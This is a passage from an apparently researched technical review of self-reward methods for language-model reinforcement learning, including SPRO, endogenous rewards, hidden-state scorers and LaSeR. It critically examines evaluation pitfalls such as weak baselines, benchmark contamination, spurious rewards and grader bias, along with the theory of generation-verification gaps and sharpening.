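It then subtracts the average of this sum over all rollouts for the same prompt that reach token *t*. If only two rollouts reach token 20, with sums of 0.3 and 0.1, they get +0.1 and −0.1 there. A rollout that continues after all the others have ended gets zero for the extra tokens, so it isn't rewarded for being longer.

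SPRO adds this number to the ordinary GRPO advantage, which still comes from a verifier with gold labels. The policy and the reference start out identical, so every step score is zero until the verifier's rewards change the policy. After that, a partial solution scores higher if it has become more probable since training began. This strengthens useful habits that the verifier has started to reward, along with any useless ones that happened to accompany correct answers.

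SPRO's test accuracy was 12.9% higher than plain GRPO's and 7.2% higher than that of PRIME, which trains a separate model for step rewards. These gains measure what the step scores add to gold labels, and are little evidence of how well the scores would work alone.

The theoretical case for SPRO is weaker than its results. Wu and colleagues prove that any language model is optimal for some reward function, and conclude that a policy can serve as its own reward model. But the proof also covers a model that writes nonsense, which is optimal for a reward that favours nonsense. In practice, as Pan and colleagues point out, the optimal policy is unknown during training, so the formula uses the current policy instead, and that policy's flaws enter the reward. The reward may then credit unimportant tokens and miss important ones.

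### A reward from next-token training

Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Generalist Reward Models*, make a bolder claim. They argue that ordinary next-token training already gives a model a general reward function, with no preference data at all. They call it the endogenous reward, and derive it from inverse reinforcement learning, which looks for a reward that would make an expert's observed behaviour optimal:

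1. Treat every token in the training text as an expert's choice.
2. Assume that the expert chooses token *a* after text *s* with probability proportional to exp(*Q*(*s*,*a*)/α). Here *Q* is the total reward the expert can expect from that choice onwards, and α sets how much randomness the expert keeps.
3. Find the *Q* that makes the training text most probable. Next-token training solves the same problem, because a language model's probabilities are proportional to the exponentials of its logits, the raw scores it computes for each token. The logits are therefore a solution for *Q*.
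4. Subtract the value of the next position, *s'*, from *Q* to recover the reward for a single token.

The result is

$$r(s,a)=\alpha\log\pi(a\mid s)+V(s)-V(s'),\qquad V(s)=\alpha\log\sum_{a}\exp\big(Q(s,a)/\alpha\big)$$

When the reward is summed over a whole answer, the intermediate *V* terms cancel, leaving α log π(*y*|*x*) + *V*(*x*). Since *V*(*x*) is the same for every answer to a prompt, the endogenous reward ranks answers by their plain log-probability. In the example above, it would favour answer B.

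The derivation thus offers a justification for a confidence reward that other researchers already used. It assumes that the people who wrote the training text were close to optimal for the reward that matters, so that a probable answer is a good one. If they weren't, the method recovers a reward under which the text would be optimal, misconceptions and advertising included, and a common false answer gets a higher reward than a rare true one. Li and colleagues acknowledge that training could amplify a model's biases in this way, and suggest occasional corrections from people or rules.

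The assumption is more plausible for fine-tuning, where developers choose the demonstrations. *Beyond Imitation* (2025) proves a similar equivalence for that case. It measures the reward relative to a baseline, so the reward again depends on how much training changed the model. *LC-ERD* (2026) goes further, concluding from the identity that pretraining builds in a reward for the logical consistency of the data. The proof doesn't show that, because a model that fits the text also fits its illogical parts.

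Li and colleagues also prove that the gap to the expert grows at most in proportion to answer length after reinforcement learning on the endogenous reward, and at most with the square of the length for the original model. These are upper limits, so they don't prove that training narrows the actual gap.

Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct used this reward to pick the better of two answers on RM-Bench, a test for reward models. It was right 70.2% of the time, about the same as the best of four trained reward models (70.1%). Its strength was in chat, where it scored 84.7%. It scored 56.7% on mathematics and 53.2% on code, not far above guessing and below the best trained models. Qwen's developers had also trained this model on preference data, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of next-token training.

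Using a frozen copy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B as the training signal for the same model raised its average on five mathematics tests from 33.0% to 38.8%. More than a third of that gain came from one test, Minerva. In one of the researchers' examples, the model drifted into nonsense and Python code before this training and gave a short, clear solution after it.

Freezing the scorer doesn't stop sharpening. With the run's KL coefficient of 0.01 and an α of 1, training that reaches its exact optimum raises each original probability to the 101st power and then rescales, so virtually all the probability goes to the most probable answer. Li and colleagues conclude that a second round would gain nothing, because the first already produces the best policy for its reward.

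In open-ended writing, the most probable text is usually a cliché. Wang, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Triviality Corrected Endogenous Reward*, found that the reward still improved most writing scores, but pushed models towards predictable, repetitive prose. They call this triviality bias. Their correction compares a specialist model, π_s, fine-tuned on good writing, with the same model before fine-tuning, π_b:

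$$r=\log\pi_s+k\,(1-\pi_s)^{\lambda}\log\frac{\pi_s}{\pi_b}$$

With *k* and λ set to 1, a common word to which the two models give probabilities of 0.95 and 0.94 scores −0.05. A distinctive word that fine-tuning raised from 0.05 to 0.30 scores +0.05, whereas its log-probability alone is −1.20. On literature and arts prompts, a Qwen model scored 63.1 after fine-tuning, 64.6 with the plain endogenous reward and 67.8 with the corrected one. Wang and colleagues describe these gains as free of external supervision, but their method fine-tunes on good writing and places a reference text in every GRPO group.

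### A scorer for hidden states

A model's output probabilities reflect only the end of its computation. In *Mining Intrinsic Rewards from LLM Hidden States for Efficient Best-of-N Sampling*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) looked for signs of correctness earlier, in the hidden states. They averaged the hidden states over each solution to a MATH problem and fitted a linear classifier, which distinguished correct solutions from incorrect ones with about 80% accuracy at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B. Some of that accuracy may come from recognising easy questions, since hidden states also encode the question.

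Their reward model, SWIFT, joins the hidden states of all layers into one long vector *h_t* for each token. A linear map turns the vector into a token reward *r_t* and a gate *g_t* between 0 and 1, and the answer's score is the gated average:

$$R=\frac{\sum_t g_t\,r_t}{\sum_t g_t}$$

If three tokens have rewards of 2, −1 and 0.5 and gates of 0.9, 0.1 and 0.5, the score is 1.95/1.5 = 1.3. Training adjusts the map so that the logistic function of this score, here 0.79, predicts whether the answer is correct. The trained gates and rewards give large weights to numbers, to words such as "answer" and to the marker that ends the model's turn. The score may therefore partly reflect whether a solution finished properly.

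The scorer has between 180,000 and 300,000 parameters, depending on the language model, while the reward models in the comparison have about 7 to 13 billion. For each dataset, Guo and colleagues trained the scorer on 6,000 questions with eight labelled answers each, then used it to pick the best of several new answers. On MATH, Llama-3.1-8B solved 47.2% of problems with one attempt. When SWIFT chose from 64 attempts, it picked a correct answer for 62.6% of problems, compared with 53.4% for the best outside reward model. Recognising easy questions can't improve these choices, because the test compares answers to the same question.

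The comparison still favours SWIFT somewhat, because only SWIFT learned from the hidden states of the model it was scoring. Guo and colleagues also fine-tuned one of the outside reward models on the same datasets and on answers from their experiments. The fine-tuned model averaged 51.1% on MATH across three language models, compared with 57.5% for SWIFT, but nearly matched SWIFT on GSM8K, with 88.4% compared with 89.0%.

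### Do such scorers transfer?

A scorer fitted to one kind of answer may fail on another. *Circe* (Miao, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested two earlier probes, which are classifiers trained with labels to read a model's hidden states, on answers written by Llama3-8B-Instruct. ITI was trained on labelled candidate answers to TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. MIND was trained on hallucination labels that a program built from Wikipedia. The measure was AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, so guessing gives 50%.

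| Method | Trained on labels? | TruthfulQA | GSM8K | MATH | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ITI | Yes | 48.1% | 48.4% | 57.5% | 53.1% |
| MIND | Yes | 52.0% | 53.0% | 56.9% | 45.8% |
| CoE-R | No | 57.2% | 71.2% | 75.2% | 60.2% |
| Circe | No | 62.9% | 76.1% | 79.8% | 66.3% |

CoE-R measures how far and at what angle the hidden states move from layer to layer. Circe combines these measurements with the tokens' probability and a measure of how well different parts of the network push in the same direction.

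Both probes, ITI and MIND, stayed near chance. This doesn't contradict Guo and colleagues, who trained and tested their scorer on answers to the same kind of question from the same model, while ITI and MIND had to transfer to new material. ITI's result on TruthfulQA is the most informative, because ITI had trained on the same questions and new answers alone were enough to make it fail.

Circe's lead is partly due to labels. Miao and colleagues chose the weights of its three components from 5,151 combinations, using labelled answers to a fifth of the questions in each main benchmark, including GSM8K, MATH and MMLU. CoE-R needed no such weights and still beat both probes everywhere. However, *Latent Thinking Optimization* (2025) reports that reward models trained on internal representations transferred well between domains. How well a learned scorer transfers probably depends on its training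 data and on how similar the new answers are to that data. These AUROC figures don't measure how a score would behave as a training reward, where training would push the policy toward answers that the score wrongly rates highly.

### A token that carries the score

In *LaSeR*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025) train the policy to output its own score. They first tried the implicit reward but found it unreliable for judging solutions, because its size grows with the length of the answer and wrong solutions tend to be longer than right ones.

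LaSeR avoids this by looking at one position only. It reserves a special token, *z*, that the model never normally uses. When an answer ends, the method reads the probability of *z* as the next token and computes

$$r_s=\beta_v\big(\log\pi(z\mid x,y)-c\big)$$

where *c* is the token's average log-probability under the reference model. An extra term in the training loss pulls *r_s* towards 1 for correct answers and 0 for wrong ones, as judged by a verifier with gold labels.

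If *c* is −20 and β_v is 0.1, a correct answer should raise the log-probability of *z* to −10. The model would then produce the token about one time in 22,000, so the score barely affects its normal output. Because *z* is so improbable under the reference model, the normalising constant *Z* is almost exactly 1, and the score needs no correction for the prompt. Reading the score takes at most one extra token, whereas a written verdict needs a second prompt and a second piece of text.

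The verifier keeps correcting the score as the policy changes, so the score can't drift far from the verifier's verdicts on the training questions. LaSeR therefore needs gold labels throughout training. Its score is most useful afterwards, when the model must rank or weight its answers to questions that have no gold labels.

### When the policy moves away from its scorer

A scorer fitted once and then frozen still counts as self-reward under Pan and colleagues' definition. Guo and colleagues used SWIFT only to select answers. To train a policy with it, a developer would have to decide which model supplies the hidden states, an important choice that the term "self-reward" does not specify.

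The reward could come from a frozen copy of the original model. The scorer would then in effect be an ordinary frozen reward model initialized from the policy's weights, and the policy would gradually learn to write text unlike anything in the scorer's training data.

The hidden states could also come from the current policy, which saves running a second model. Only the linear map is then frozen, and each update changes the hidden states it receives, so the score of a given text can change. Guo and colleagues say that SWIFT needs separate training for each language model, and a policy may change enough over long training to count as a different model. ITI's failure on new answers to familiar questions suggests that the change needn't be large to cause problems.

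Refitting the scorer would help, but it requires new labels for the policy's new answers. If the training questions have an answer key, a program can produce those labels, but it could also compute the reward directly. A learned self-reward is therefore most useful when some questions have labels but the ones needed for training the policy don't. In that case, the scorer has to transfer from the labeled questions to the unlabeled ones.

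Constant refitting also doesn't guarantee a good reward. *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) trains a separate reward model alongside the policy to distinguish expert solutions from the policy's own. In some runs, the learned reward rose without any lasting gain in accuracy. This happened more often when the reward model scored every token than when it gave a single score, because scoring every token amplified its mistakes.

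## How much of the reported improvement is real?

Most reported gains from self-reward are differences between benchmark scores before and after training. Several things can widen that difference even if the model's reasoning doesn't improve, and the best-known experiments had more than one of them.

### Baselines that start too low

The simplest reason a reported improvement can be too large is that the starting score is too low. In 2025, Chandak, Goel and Prabhu reviewed seven widely shared papers on reinforcement learning for language models, three of them about confidence rewards. They compared each paper's score for the untrained model with scores that Qwen's developers or independent evaluators had published for the same model. Most of the papers reported a much lower starting score. In quite a few cases, the trained model scored below the published result for the untrained one. Differences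 in ordinary settings can cause such gaps, including the prompt format, the sampling temperature, the limit on answer length, and the program that extracts the final answer.

Some of the independent scores came from *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025), which evaluated many models with the same software and tuned the sampling settings for each. The same check can be applied to results on voting and self-certainty. The last row below uses a starting score that Zhao and colleagues measured for Qwen2.5-3B and a run from *Co-rewarding* (2025) that trained the same model with self-certainty.

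| Training and test | Reported start | After training | Start measured elsewhere | Gain, reported → recomputed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TTRL, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, MATH-500 | 50.6% | 84.2% | 64.3% | 33.6 → 19.9 points |
| TTRL, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, MATH-500 | 33.0% | 80.0% | 51.7% | 47.0 → 28.3 points |
| Self-certainty, Qwen2.5-3B, GSM8K | 19.5% | 80.5% | 67.3% | 61.0 → 13.2 points |

The recomputed gains are rough, because a better evaluation might also have raised the scores after training. Hochlehnert and colleagues made a fairer comparison by running the same evaluation on Qwen2.5-Math-7B and three models trained from it with rewards from outside the model. On MATH-500, the trained models scored 12 to 15 points above the original model's 64.3%. This suggests that reinforcement learning can produce a real gain on this model, but one about half the size of the widely publicized gains.

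Sometimes a low baseline can be spotted from a single paper's results. *Verifier-Free RL for LLMs via Intrinsic Gradient-Norm Reward* (2026) reports that a self-reward computed from the model's gradients raised Qwen2.5-7B's average in mathematics from 42.6% to 69.8%. The 3-billion-parameter model from the same family scored 48.3% before training. The larger model is unlikely to be worse at mathematics, so part of its 27-point gain probably came from fixing whatever had lowered its starting score.

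Chance also affects scores on small tests. One AIME problem is worth 3.3 points, and Hochlehnert and colleagues found that changing only the random seed could move a model's AIME 2024 score by up to 15 points.

### Test questions the model has seen

MATH-500 and AIME 2024 were on the internet, often with solutions, before Qwen's developers collected their training data. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested whether Qwen2.5 had memorised these benchmarks. They gave a model the first 60% of each problem and asked it to continue the text, because a model that hadn't been trained on the problem could only guess the rest.

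| Test set | Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed exactly | Llama3.1-8B completed exactly |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6% | 3.8% |
| AMC | 42.2% | 0% |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0% | 0% |
| AIME 2025 | 0% | 0% |
| LiveMathBench, May 2025 version | 0% | 0% |

Qwen also correctly answered 53.6% of the truncated problems from MATH-500, but only 2% of those from the fresh LiveMathBench set. The newer Qwen3 models have the same weakness. *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Tu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) found that Qwen3-14B-Base, given the first 80% of each problem's text, correctly answered 58% of the problems from MATH-500 and none of those from AIME 2025.

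Wu and colleagues argue that leaked questions distort a before-and-after comparison because they raise the score after training more than the score before it. Before training, the model gives the memorised answer a high probability but often fails to present it properly. Training fixes the presentation, so more of the memorised answers are marked correct and accuracy jumps.

To test this, they generated arithmetic problems that no model could have seen, such as a chain of ten operations on random fractions and squares. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on these problems with different rewards. Correct rewards steadily improved its accuracy, beyond the best of 16 attempts by the model before this training. Random rewards made training unstable and brought no reliable gain.

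The completion test is strong evidence that Qwen2.5 saw these benchmarks. The arithmetic experiment is weaker evidence that leakage caused the gains, because it changed the skills tested and the reward as well as using new questions. Long calculations with decimal answers need different skills from competition problems, and the researchers had to replace the right-or-wrong reward with one that gave credit for close answers. The Minerva results are evidence against leakage as the cause, since Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete almost none of those problems, yet the three models that Hochlehnert and colleagues tested gained 13 to 18 points there. On AIME 2025, however, none of the three gained more than two.

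### Rewards unrelated to correctness

The most awkward result for self-reward comes from *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025), which trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO and replaced the gold labels with steadily worse signals. The last column below compares each final score with the 64.3% baseline from Hochlehnert and colleagues. As before, this comparison calls for caution because it mixes evaluations.

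| What earned a reward | Reported gain on MATH-500, from 49.4% | Gain from 64.3% |
|---|---|---|
| The correct answer | +29.1 | +14.2 |
| The untrained model's majority answer | +27.1 | +12.2 |
| A wrong majority answer | +24.1 | +9.2 |
| Nothing (a coin flip) | +21.4 | +6.5 |
| Any answer in the required box | +13.8 | −1.1 |

A coin flip contains no information about mathematics, so the 27-point gain from voting is much weaker evidence for voting than it appears. Only the 5.7 points by which voting beat the coin flip depend on the votes. Gold labels beat the coin flip by 7.7 points. On this reading, voting still did well, achieving about three-quarters of the gold labels' margin, but both margins are small. Each score has a sampling error of about two points.

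Random rewards can change a model because GRPO clips its updates. Each rollout is as likely to get a positive advantage as a negative one, so without clipping the updates should cancel out. But once a token's probability has risen by more than a set limit, say 20%, positive advantages stop having any effect while negative ones still push it down. When it has fallen by more than the limit, the reverse happens. For a token that starts at 0.5, the limits are 0.4 and 0.6, and the upward and downward corrections roughly balance. For a token at 0.85, the upper limit is 1.02, which is impossible for a probability to reach. Only the upward correction is left, so random rewards make likely tokens more likely. Oertell, Zhan and colleagues reproduced this drift in a toy problem with two equally good actions. GRPO moved towards whichever action had been more probable at the start, while a standard algorithm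 without these features did not.

GRPO with a random reward therefore inherently tends to sharpen, much as a confidence reward is designed to do. Researchers disagree about what it sharpens in Qwen. Shao and colleagues point to Qwen's habit of writing Python code while reasoning, without running it. Answers with code were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for answers without it, and training raised the share of answers with code from 65% to over 90%. Wu and colleagues think the memorised answers matter more. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) locates layers in the network that seem to trigger memorised answers, but it treats questions the model got wrong before training and right afterwards as leaked, which assumes much of what it sets out to show.

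Neither explanation accounts for all the results. According to *Mirage or Method?* (2025), spurious rewards also helped a Llama model, which almost never wrote code, on two kinds of logic puzzle. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) studies random rewards on training data that its researchers believe Qwen2.5-Math had not seen, though the model could still have seen the test questions. A third proposal is that strong models can tolerate noisy training and that the clipping effect is too small to matter. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), which reviews the debate as it stood in October, leaves the question open because the experiments differ in their prompts, clipping and models.

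Other model families mostly did not benefit. Shao and colleagues trained eight more models, and spurious rewards either failed to improve the Llama and OLMo models or made them worse. OLMo improved substantially only with gold labels. When they reran TTRL on various models, it worked on Qwen but, with few exceptions, failed on the others. TTRL's developers had reported a 14-point gain on a Llama model, so the outcome evidently depends on the set-up as well as the model family.

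### Answers in the right format

A correct solution gets no credit on a benchmark if the grading program can't find it. In the table above, rewarding any boxed answer added 13.8 points. *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, a later post by the same researchers, reports that an irrelevant prompt raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's MATH-500 score by 19.4% over the default prompt, without any training. Wu and colleagues found that the official chat format considerably lowered the scores of Qwen's base models, and that much of the apparent gain from reinforcement learning only restored the performance the model had without that format.

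The GSM8K result from *Co-rewarding* looks like another example of this. Before training, Qwen2.5-3B solved 53.6% of MATH-500 but only 19.5% of the much easier GSM8K, so something other than arithmetic must have lowered its GSM8K score.

Learning to use a format is a real improvement for anyone who needs that format. But Chandak and colleagues point out that a developer can get the same effect from a better prompt or a few worked examples, without changing any weights. A self-reward method should at least beat what those can achieve. *Online SFT for LLM Reasoning* (2025), which describes a related method, partly meets this standard. It trains a model on its own answers with no reward at all, and the trained model beat the untrained Qwen2.5-Math-7B even at the sampling temperature that suited the untrained model best. However, temperature is only one of the settings, and this is again the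 model that had memorised half of MATH-500.

On factual questions, a model can also raise its score by guessing where it used to give no answer. Tu and colleagues compared Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct with a reasoning model of the same size trained by reinforcement learning. Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct left 2,492 questions unanswered, and the reasoning model left 63. On questions that both models attempted, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct was right 17.4% of the time and the reasoning model 17.1%. Fine-tuning on reasoning examples had the same effect, so the effect is not specific to training with a reward.

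### When the grader shares the judge's bias

Open-ended chat questions have no answer key, so researchers usually have another language model compare the answers. If that grader favors long answers as much as the trained model does when judging its own, training makes the answers longer and the benchmark score rises. The two judges then agree because they share a bias, but their agreement can be mistaken for independent confirmation.

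A grader's preference for longer answers could have a large effect. The answers of Yuan and colleagues' model grew by about 1,460 characters. Suppose every extra 1,000 characters adds 0.5, a made-up figure, to the log-odds that the grader prefers an answer. The added length would then account for most of the rise they reported, taking a win rate of 10% to about 19% without any change in quality.

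Length-controlled win rates remove most of the effect of answer length, and they erased nearly all of the self-rewarded Mistral model's gain. They don't correct for a bias toward confident phrasing or tidy lists that the model and the AI grader share. Tu and colleagues also warn that small changes, such as reordering the options or moving the instructions within the prompt, can shift an AI grader's scores by as much as the reported gains.

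### One answer, the majority, or any of them

Single-answer accuracy doesn't show whether a model has learned something or only become more consistent. For example, an untrained model might solve one problem 60% of the time, and on another give the right answer 20% of the time and the same wrong answer 80% of the time. If training makes it always give its most common answer, it will always solve the first problem and never the second, raising its average accuracy from 40% to 50%.

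| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Single-answer accuracy | 40% | 50% |
| maj@k, for large k | 50% | 50% |
| pass@k, for large k | 100% | 50% |

Accuracy can rise by ten points while the majority answers stay the same and the model stops solving a problem it used to solve sometimes. A rise in maj@k, like the one TTRL produced, is harder to get this way. A rise in pass@k at large k suggests that the model now reaches solutions it rarely or never reached before, although a model with enough attempts will sometimes reach the right answer through faulty reasoning. The trained and untrained models also need the same number of attempts, and Tu and colleagues criticise reports that give the trained model many samples and the untrained one only a few.

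### What changes when nothing has been trained?

Problem-by-problem comparisons are noisier than averages, though they look more informative. *Phantom Gains* (Xu, Yan and colleagues, 2026) measured this noise by evaluating Qwen3-8B repeatedly without training it further, and treating the later evaluations as if they came after training.

The frozen model appeared to learn 6 of 200 MATH-500 problems and forget 9 when it gave one answer per problem and always chose the most probable token. This procedure should give the same answer every time, but the server processed requests together, which slightly alters the arithmetic and caused most of the changes. Sending requests one at a time cut the number of changed verdicts from 16 to 4.

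The usual measure of new ability did no better. It counts a problem as newly reached if the model solved it in none of *k* attempts before training and in at least one afterwards. With 128 attempts, the frozen model "newly reached" 7 of 25 AIME problems, which is what chance predicts for problems that are very hard but not impossible. If the true success rate is 0.5%, the model has a 53% chance of failing all of the first 128 attempts and a 47% chance of succeeding at least once in the next 128, so about a quarter of such problems will look newly solved.

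Requiring two successes seemed to remove the problem in the first comparison, but the false rate was still 5.8% over 110 comparisons between frozen evaluations.

Xu and colleagues therefore stopped using thresholds. They combined eleven evaluations of the untrained model into 1,408 attempts per problem, then used a statistical test to check whether the trained model's success rate was higher than the untrained model's. If the untrained model succeeded 3 times in 1,408 and the trained one once in 128, the test gives a p-value of 0.29, so the single success isn't treated as an improvement. They also corrected for testing many problems at once. When they held out each evaluation of the untrained model in turn and tested it the same way, they found no false gains.

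They then trained copies of Qwen3-8B for three rounds on the same stream of problems, none of which appeared in the tests. For the fine-tuned models, they used about the same amount of training data and changed only where the accepted answers came from. They tested the models on all 60 problems from AIME 2025 and 2026. The untrained model solved 22 of these at most five times in 1,408 attempts.

| Training | Change in accuracy, by run | Hard problems improved, of 22 |
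|---|---|---|
| Own answers that matched the majority vote | +3.3, −1.5, +0.7 points | 2, 1, 0 |
| Own answers that matched the answer key | +1.8 points | 2 |
| Reinforcement learning with the majority vote as reward | +1.6 points | 1 |
| Answers from a stronger model that matched the answer key | +13.0, +14.7, +15.8 points | 10, 11, 8 |
| None | | 0 |

The stronger model, gpt-oss-120b, had a larger advantage on the hard problems than one would expect from its higher overall gain. The second row matters most for self-reward because it shows that a perfect grader did no better on the hard problems than a majority vote. Self-training in this experiment was limited by how few good solutions the model produced to learn from, not by the quality of the reward. The stronger model could supply those solutions.

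Self-training also made the models worse at some problems they had usually solved before. Of 1,163 problems of medium difficulty, the model trained on its own correct answers lost 106 in this way, and the majority-vote model lost 88. Chance accounts for about 8. The first model's average accuracy still rose by 5.6 points in the same run.

Xu and colleagues acknowledge limits to this result. On the ten problems that the untrained model never solved, the stronger model's 5-to-2 advantage could be luck. They trained only a small set of added weights for about 270 steps and used one model family. Most answers in the reinforcement-learning run had become so long that they were cut off, so its count may be too low. The result is good evidence that short self-training mostly fails to help a model solve harder problems, but it doesn't show what longer training would do.

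### The evidence for real gains

The best evidence for self-reward comes from models other than Qwen. On OLMo-2, Intuitor did nearly as well as training on gold labels, and both Intuitor and TTRL improved some Llama models. Intuitor and EMPO also raised scores on questions outside their training sets, so those models could not simply have learned the majority answer to each test question. Self-reward therefore cannot work only by drawing out what Qwen memorised, but better formatting and more consistent answers would explain these results equally well.

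Newer problems give weaker evidence that self-reward improves a model. Shao and colleagues tested on AIME 2025, which came out after the models they trained, and found a clear advantage for gold labels. The other rewards, including majority voting, changed scores by between −0.4 and +4.5 points. The top of that range is between one and two problems out of 30. The majority-vote runs in *Phantom Gains* gained less than a point on average.

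Blind human comparisons could settle whether chat assistants really improve, but they are rare and small. The one that favoured Yuan and colleagues' later models used only 50 prompts, so its margin of error is about 14 points.

### Controls for a convincing study

Hochlehnert, Tu, Shao, Xu and their colleagues each recommend some of the following controls. A study of self-reward needs most of them, because each rules out a different explanation for the reported improvement.

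- **A fair start.** The untrained model gets its best prompt, temperature and answer length, and the same software scores both models.
- **Comparison rewards.** Further runs use random rewards, a reward for format alone, and gold labels, with everything else unchanged. The self-reward deserves credit only for what it adds to the first two.
- **Another model family.** At least one model should have no unusual record on the benchmark.
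- **Fresh questions.** The main test postdates the model's training data or comes from a generator, and older tests go through the completion check.
- **Equal attempts.** Both models get the same number of samples, and the results include maj@k and pass@k over a range of *k*.
- **A frozen model.** It goes through the whole evaluation repeatedly. Xu and colleagues found four repetitions too few and nine about enough.
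- **Repeated runs.** Training uses at least three seeds, and tests as small as AIME need at least ten evaluations.
- **A record of losses.** The report lists problems the model can no longer solve, along with refusals, answer length and the share of answers cut off.
- **Independent graders for open-ended work.** These include length-controlled scores, several grading prompts, and blind human comparisons on hundreds of prompts.

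Cost is not a good reason to leave out these controls, at least in small studies. Xu and colleagues spent about $400 on all the extra controls in their audit, mostly to repeat the training with different seeds.

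## Where can improvement come from if no new labels enter?

A model that trains on its own scores receives new prompts but no new information about which answers are right, so it is hard to see how this training could teach it anything.

Information theory has an exact version of this objection, called the data-processing inequality. Let *A* be the correct answers to a set of prompts, *W* the model's weights before self-training, and *W′* its weights afterwards. Training computes *W′* from *W*, the prompts and some random numbers, so for any given prompts

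$$I(A;W')\le I(A;W)$$

where *I* measures how much one quantity reveals about another.

*Self-Improvement in Language Models* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2024) accepts the inequality but argues that it limits how much information a model holds, not how easily the model can use it. The number 8,051 determines its prime factors, 83 and 97, but most people need a while to find them. Someone who works them out and memorises them can answer faster next time, with no new information from outside. Self-training could help a model in the same way if the model holds knowledge that its ordinary answers don't express and the self-reward can identify that knowledge.

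### Judging can be easier than answering

One place to look for such knowledge is in a model's judgments. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, measure how much these could add before any training takes place. The policy π writes answers, and the same model judges them. Each answer gets a weight *w*(*x*,*y*), for example 1 if the judge accepts it and 0 if not. Multiplying the policy by these weights and rescaling gives a filtered policy:

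$$\pi_w(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi(y\mid x)\,w(x,y)$$

The generation-verification gap is the difference in accuracy between the two:

$$\mathrm{gap}(\pi)=\mathrm{Acc}(\pi_w)-\mathrm{Acc}(\pi)$$

Suppose a model answers a question correctly 40% of the time, and its judge accepts 90% of correct answers and 30% of wrong ones. Of all answers, 36% are correct and accepted, and 18% are wrong and accepted. Two-thirds of the accepted answers are therefore correct, compared with 40% of all answers, so the gap is 27 points. Dividing the gap by the room for improvement, which is 60 points, gives a relative gap of 44%.

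The gap improves the model only if training then reproduces the filtered policy. Song and colleagues show that accuracy rises by at least the gap minus any accuracy lost in this training step. The policy also has to give varied answers, since filtering can't help if every answer is the same.

Measuring the gap separately also shows that some gains are false. In training runs on GSM8K, two models improved in the first round by more than the gap could explain. The extra improvement came from learning the required answer format.

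Song and colleagues measured the gap for pretrained models from the Qwen, Llama and Yi families, with 128 answers per question and one verdict on each. Trivia questions and small sudoku puzzles gave the clearest contrast:

| Qwen-2 model | Trivia accuracy | Trivia gap | Sudoku accuracy | Sudoku gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 13.9% | 0.0 points | 0.6% | 0.0 points |
| 7B | 29.1% | 0.8 points | 2.1% | −0.1 points |
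| 72B | 41.5% | 0.3 points | 8.8% | 17.0 points |

Having models judge their own answers added almost nothing on trivia, at any model size. To check who wrote a novel, a model must recall the same fact it needs to answer the question.

Sudoku is the standard example of a puzzle that is hard to solve and easy to check, but only the largest models benefited from this difference. Song and colleagues suggest that the smaller models never learned to check sudoku because pretraining data contains plenty of checked mathematics but little checked sudoku. They proposed this explanation after seeing the results and did not test it. Whatever the reason, a task that is easy to check in principle provides no useful signal until the model can check it.

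On mathematics, the relative gap grew steadily with the computing power used in pretraining, provided the judge reasoned before giving a score. When different models were paired, a stronger judge widened the gap, but a stronger writer narrowed it because its mistakes were harder to spot. A larger model that judges itself is stronger in both roles, so the growth in the relative gap means that better judging outweighed the subtler mistakes in these model families.

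On GSM8K, the gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds, at about the same rate for models from 7 to 72 billion parameters. In the example above, accuracy would rise from 40% to 67%, then 86%, then 95% if the judge's errors were independent from round to round. But if the judge always reaches the same verdict on the same answer, the first round removes everything it would ever reject, and accuracy stays at 67%. The rapid fall in the gap suggests that real judges are closer to the second case.

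As the rounds of self-training continued, pass@k rose for small *k* but fell for large *k*. Song and colleagues think the model stops producing some rare correct answers because the judge fails to recognise them.

Combining different ways of asking a model for a verdict can yield a little more improvement. For the 72-billion-parameter Qwen-2 model, three grading methods gave gaps of 2.1 to 2.5 points when used separately, and keeping only answers that passed all three gave a gap of 3.7 points. The methods made partly different mistakes, even though the same weights produced all the verdicts.

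### Sharpening towards the most probable answer

Huang and colleagues look for hidden knowledge somewhere simpler, in the probabilities a model gives to whole answers. A model can easily compute the probability of a given answer, but finding its most probable answer can be very hard.

Suppose a model begins its answer with word A with probability 0.6 or word B with probability 0.4. Three endings can follow A, with probabilities 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, while one ending follows B with probability 0.9. Choosing the most probable word at each step produces an answer that starts with A and has probability 0.24, but the most probable answer starts with B and has probability 0.36. With thousands of possible words and long answers, finding the most probable answer is NP-hard in the worst case, so nobody knows a method that is always fast.

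Sharpening training does this search in advance. Let *y*\*(*x*) be the original model's most probable answer to a prompt. A new model π̂ counts as (ε, δ)-sharpened if

$$\Pr_{x}\big[\hat\pi(y^{*}(x)\mid x)\ge 1-\delta\big]\ge 1-\epsilon$$

With ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.1, the new model must give the original model's top-ranked answer at least 90% of the time on at least 95% of prompts. Once that answer has a probability above one half, choosing the most probable token at each step always produces it.

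How much sampling this takes depends on how often the original model already produces its favourite answer. Huang and colleagues express this as a coverage coefficient:

$$C=\mathbb{E}_{x}\left[\frac{1}{\pi_{0}(y^{*}(x)\mid x)}\right]$$

If the favourite has a probability of 1% on every prompt, *C* is 100. A hundred samples would then miss the favourite 37% of the time, and 500 samples would miss it less than 1% of the time. Huang and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, any method that can only sample answers and read their probabilities needs a number of samples that grows with *C*/ε², apart from logarithmic factors and a term for the complexity of the model class. A simple method that samples many answers to each prompt, keeps the most probable one, and fine-tunes on the results comes close to this limit.

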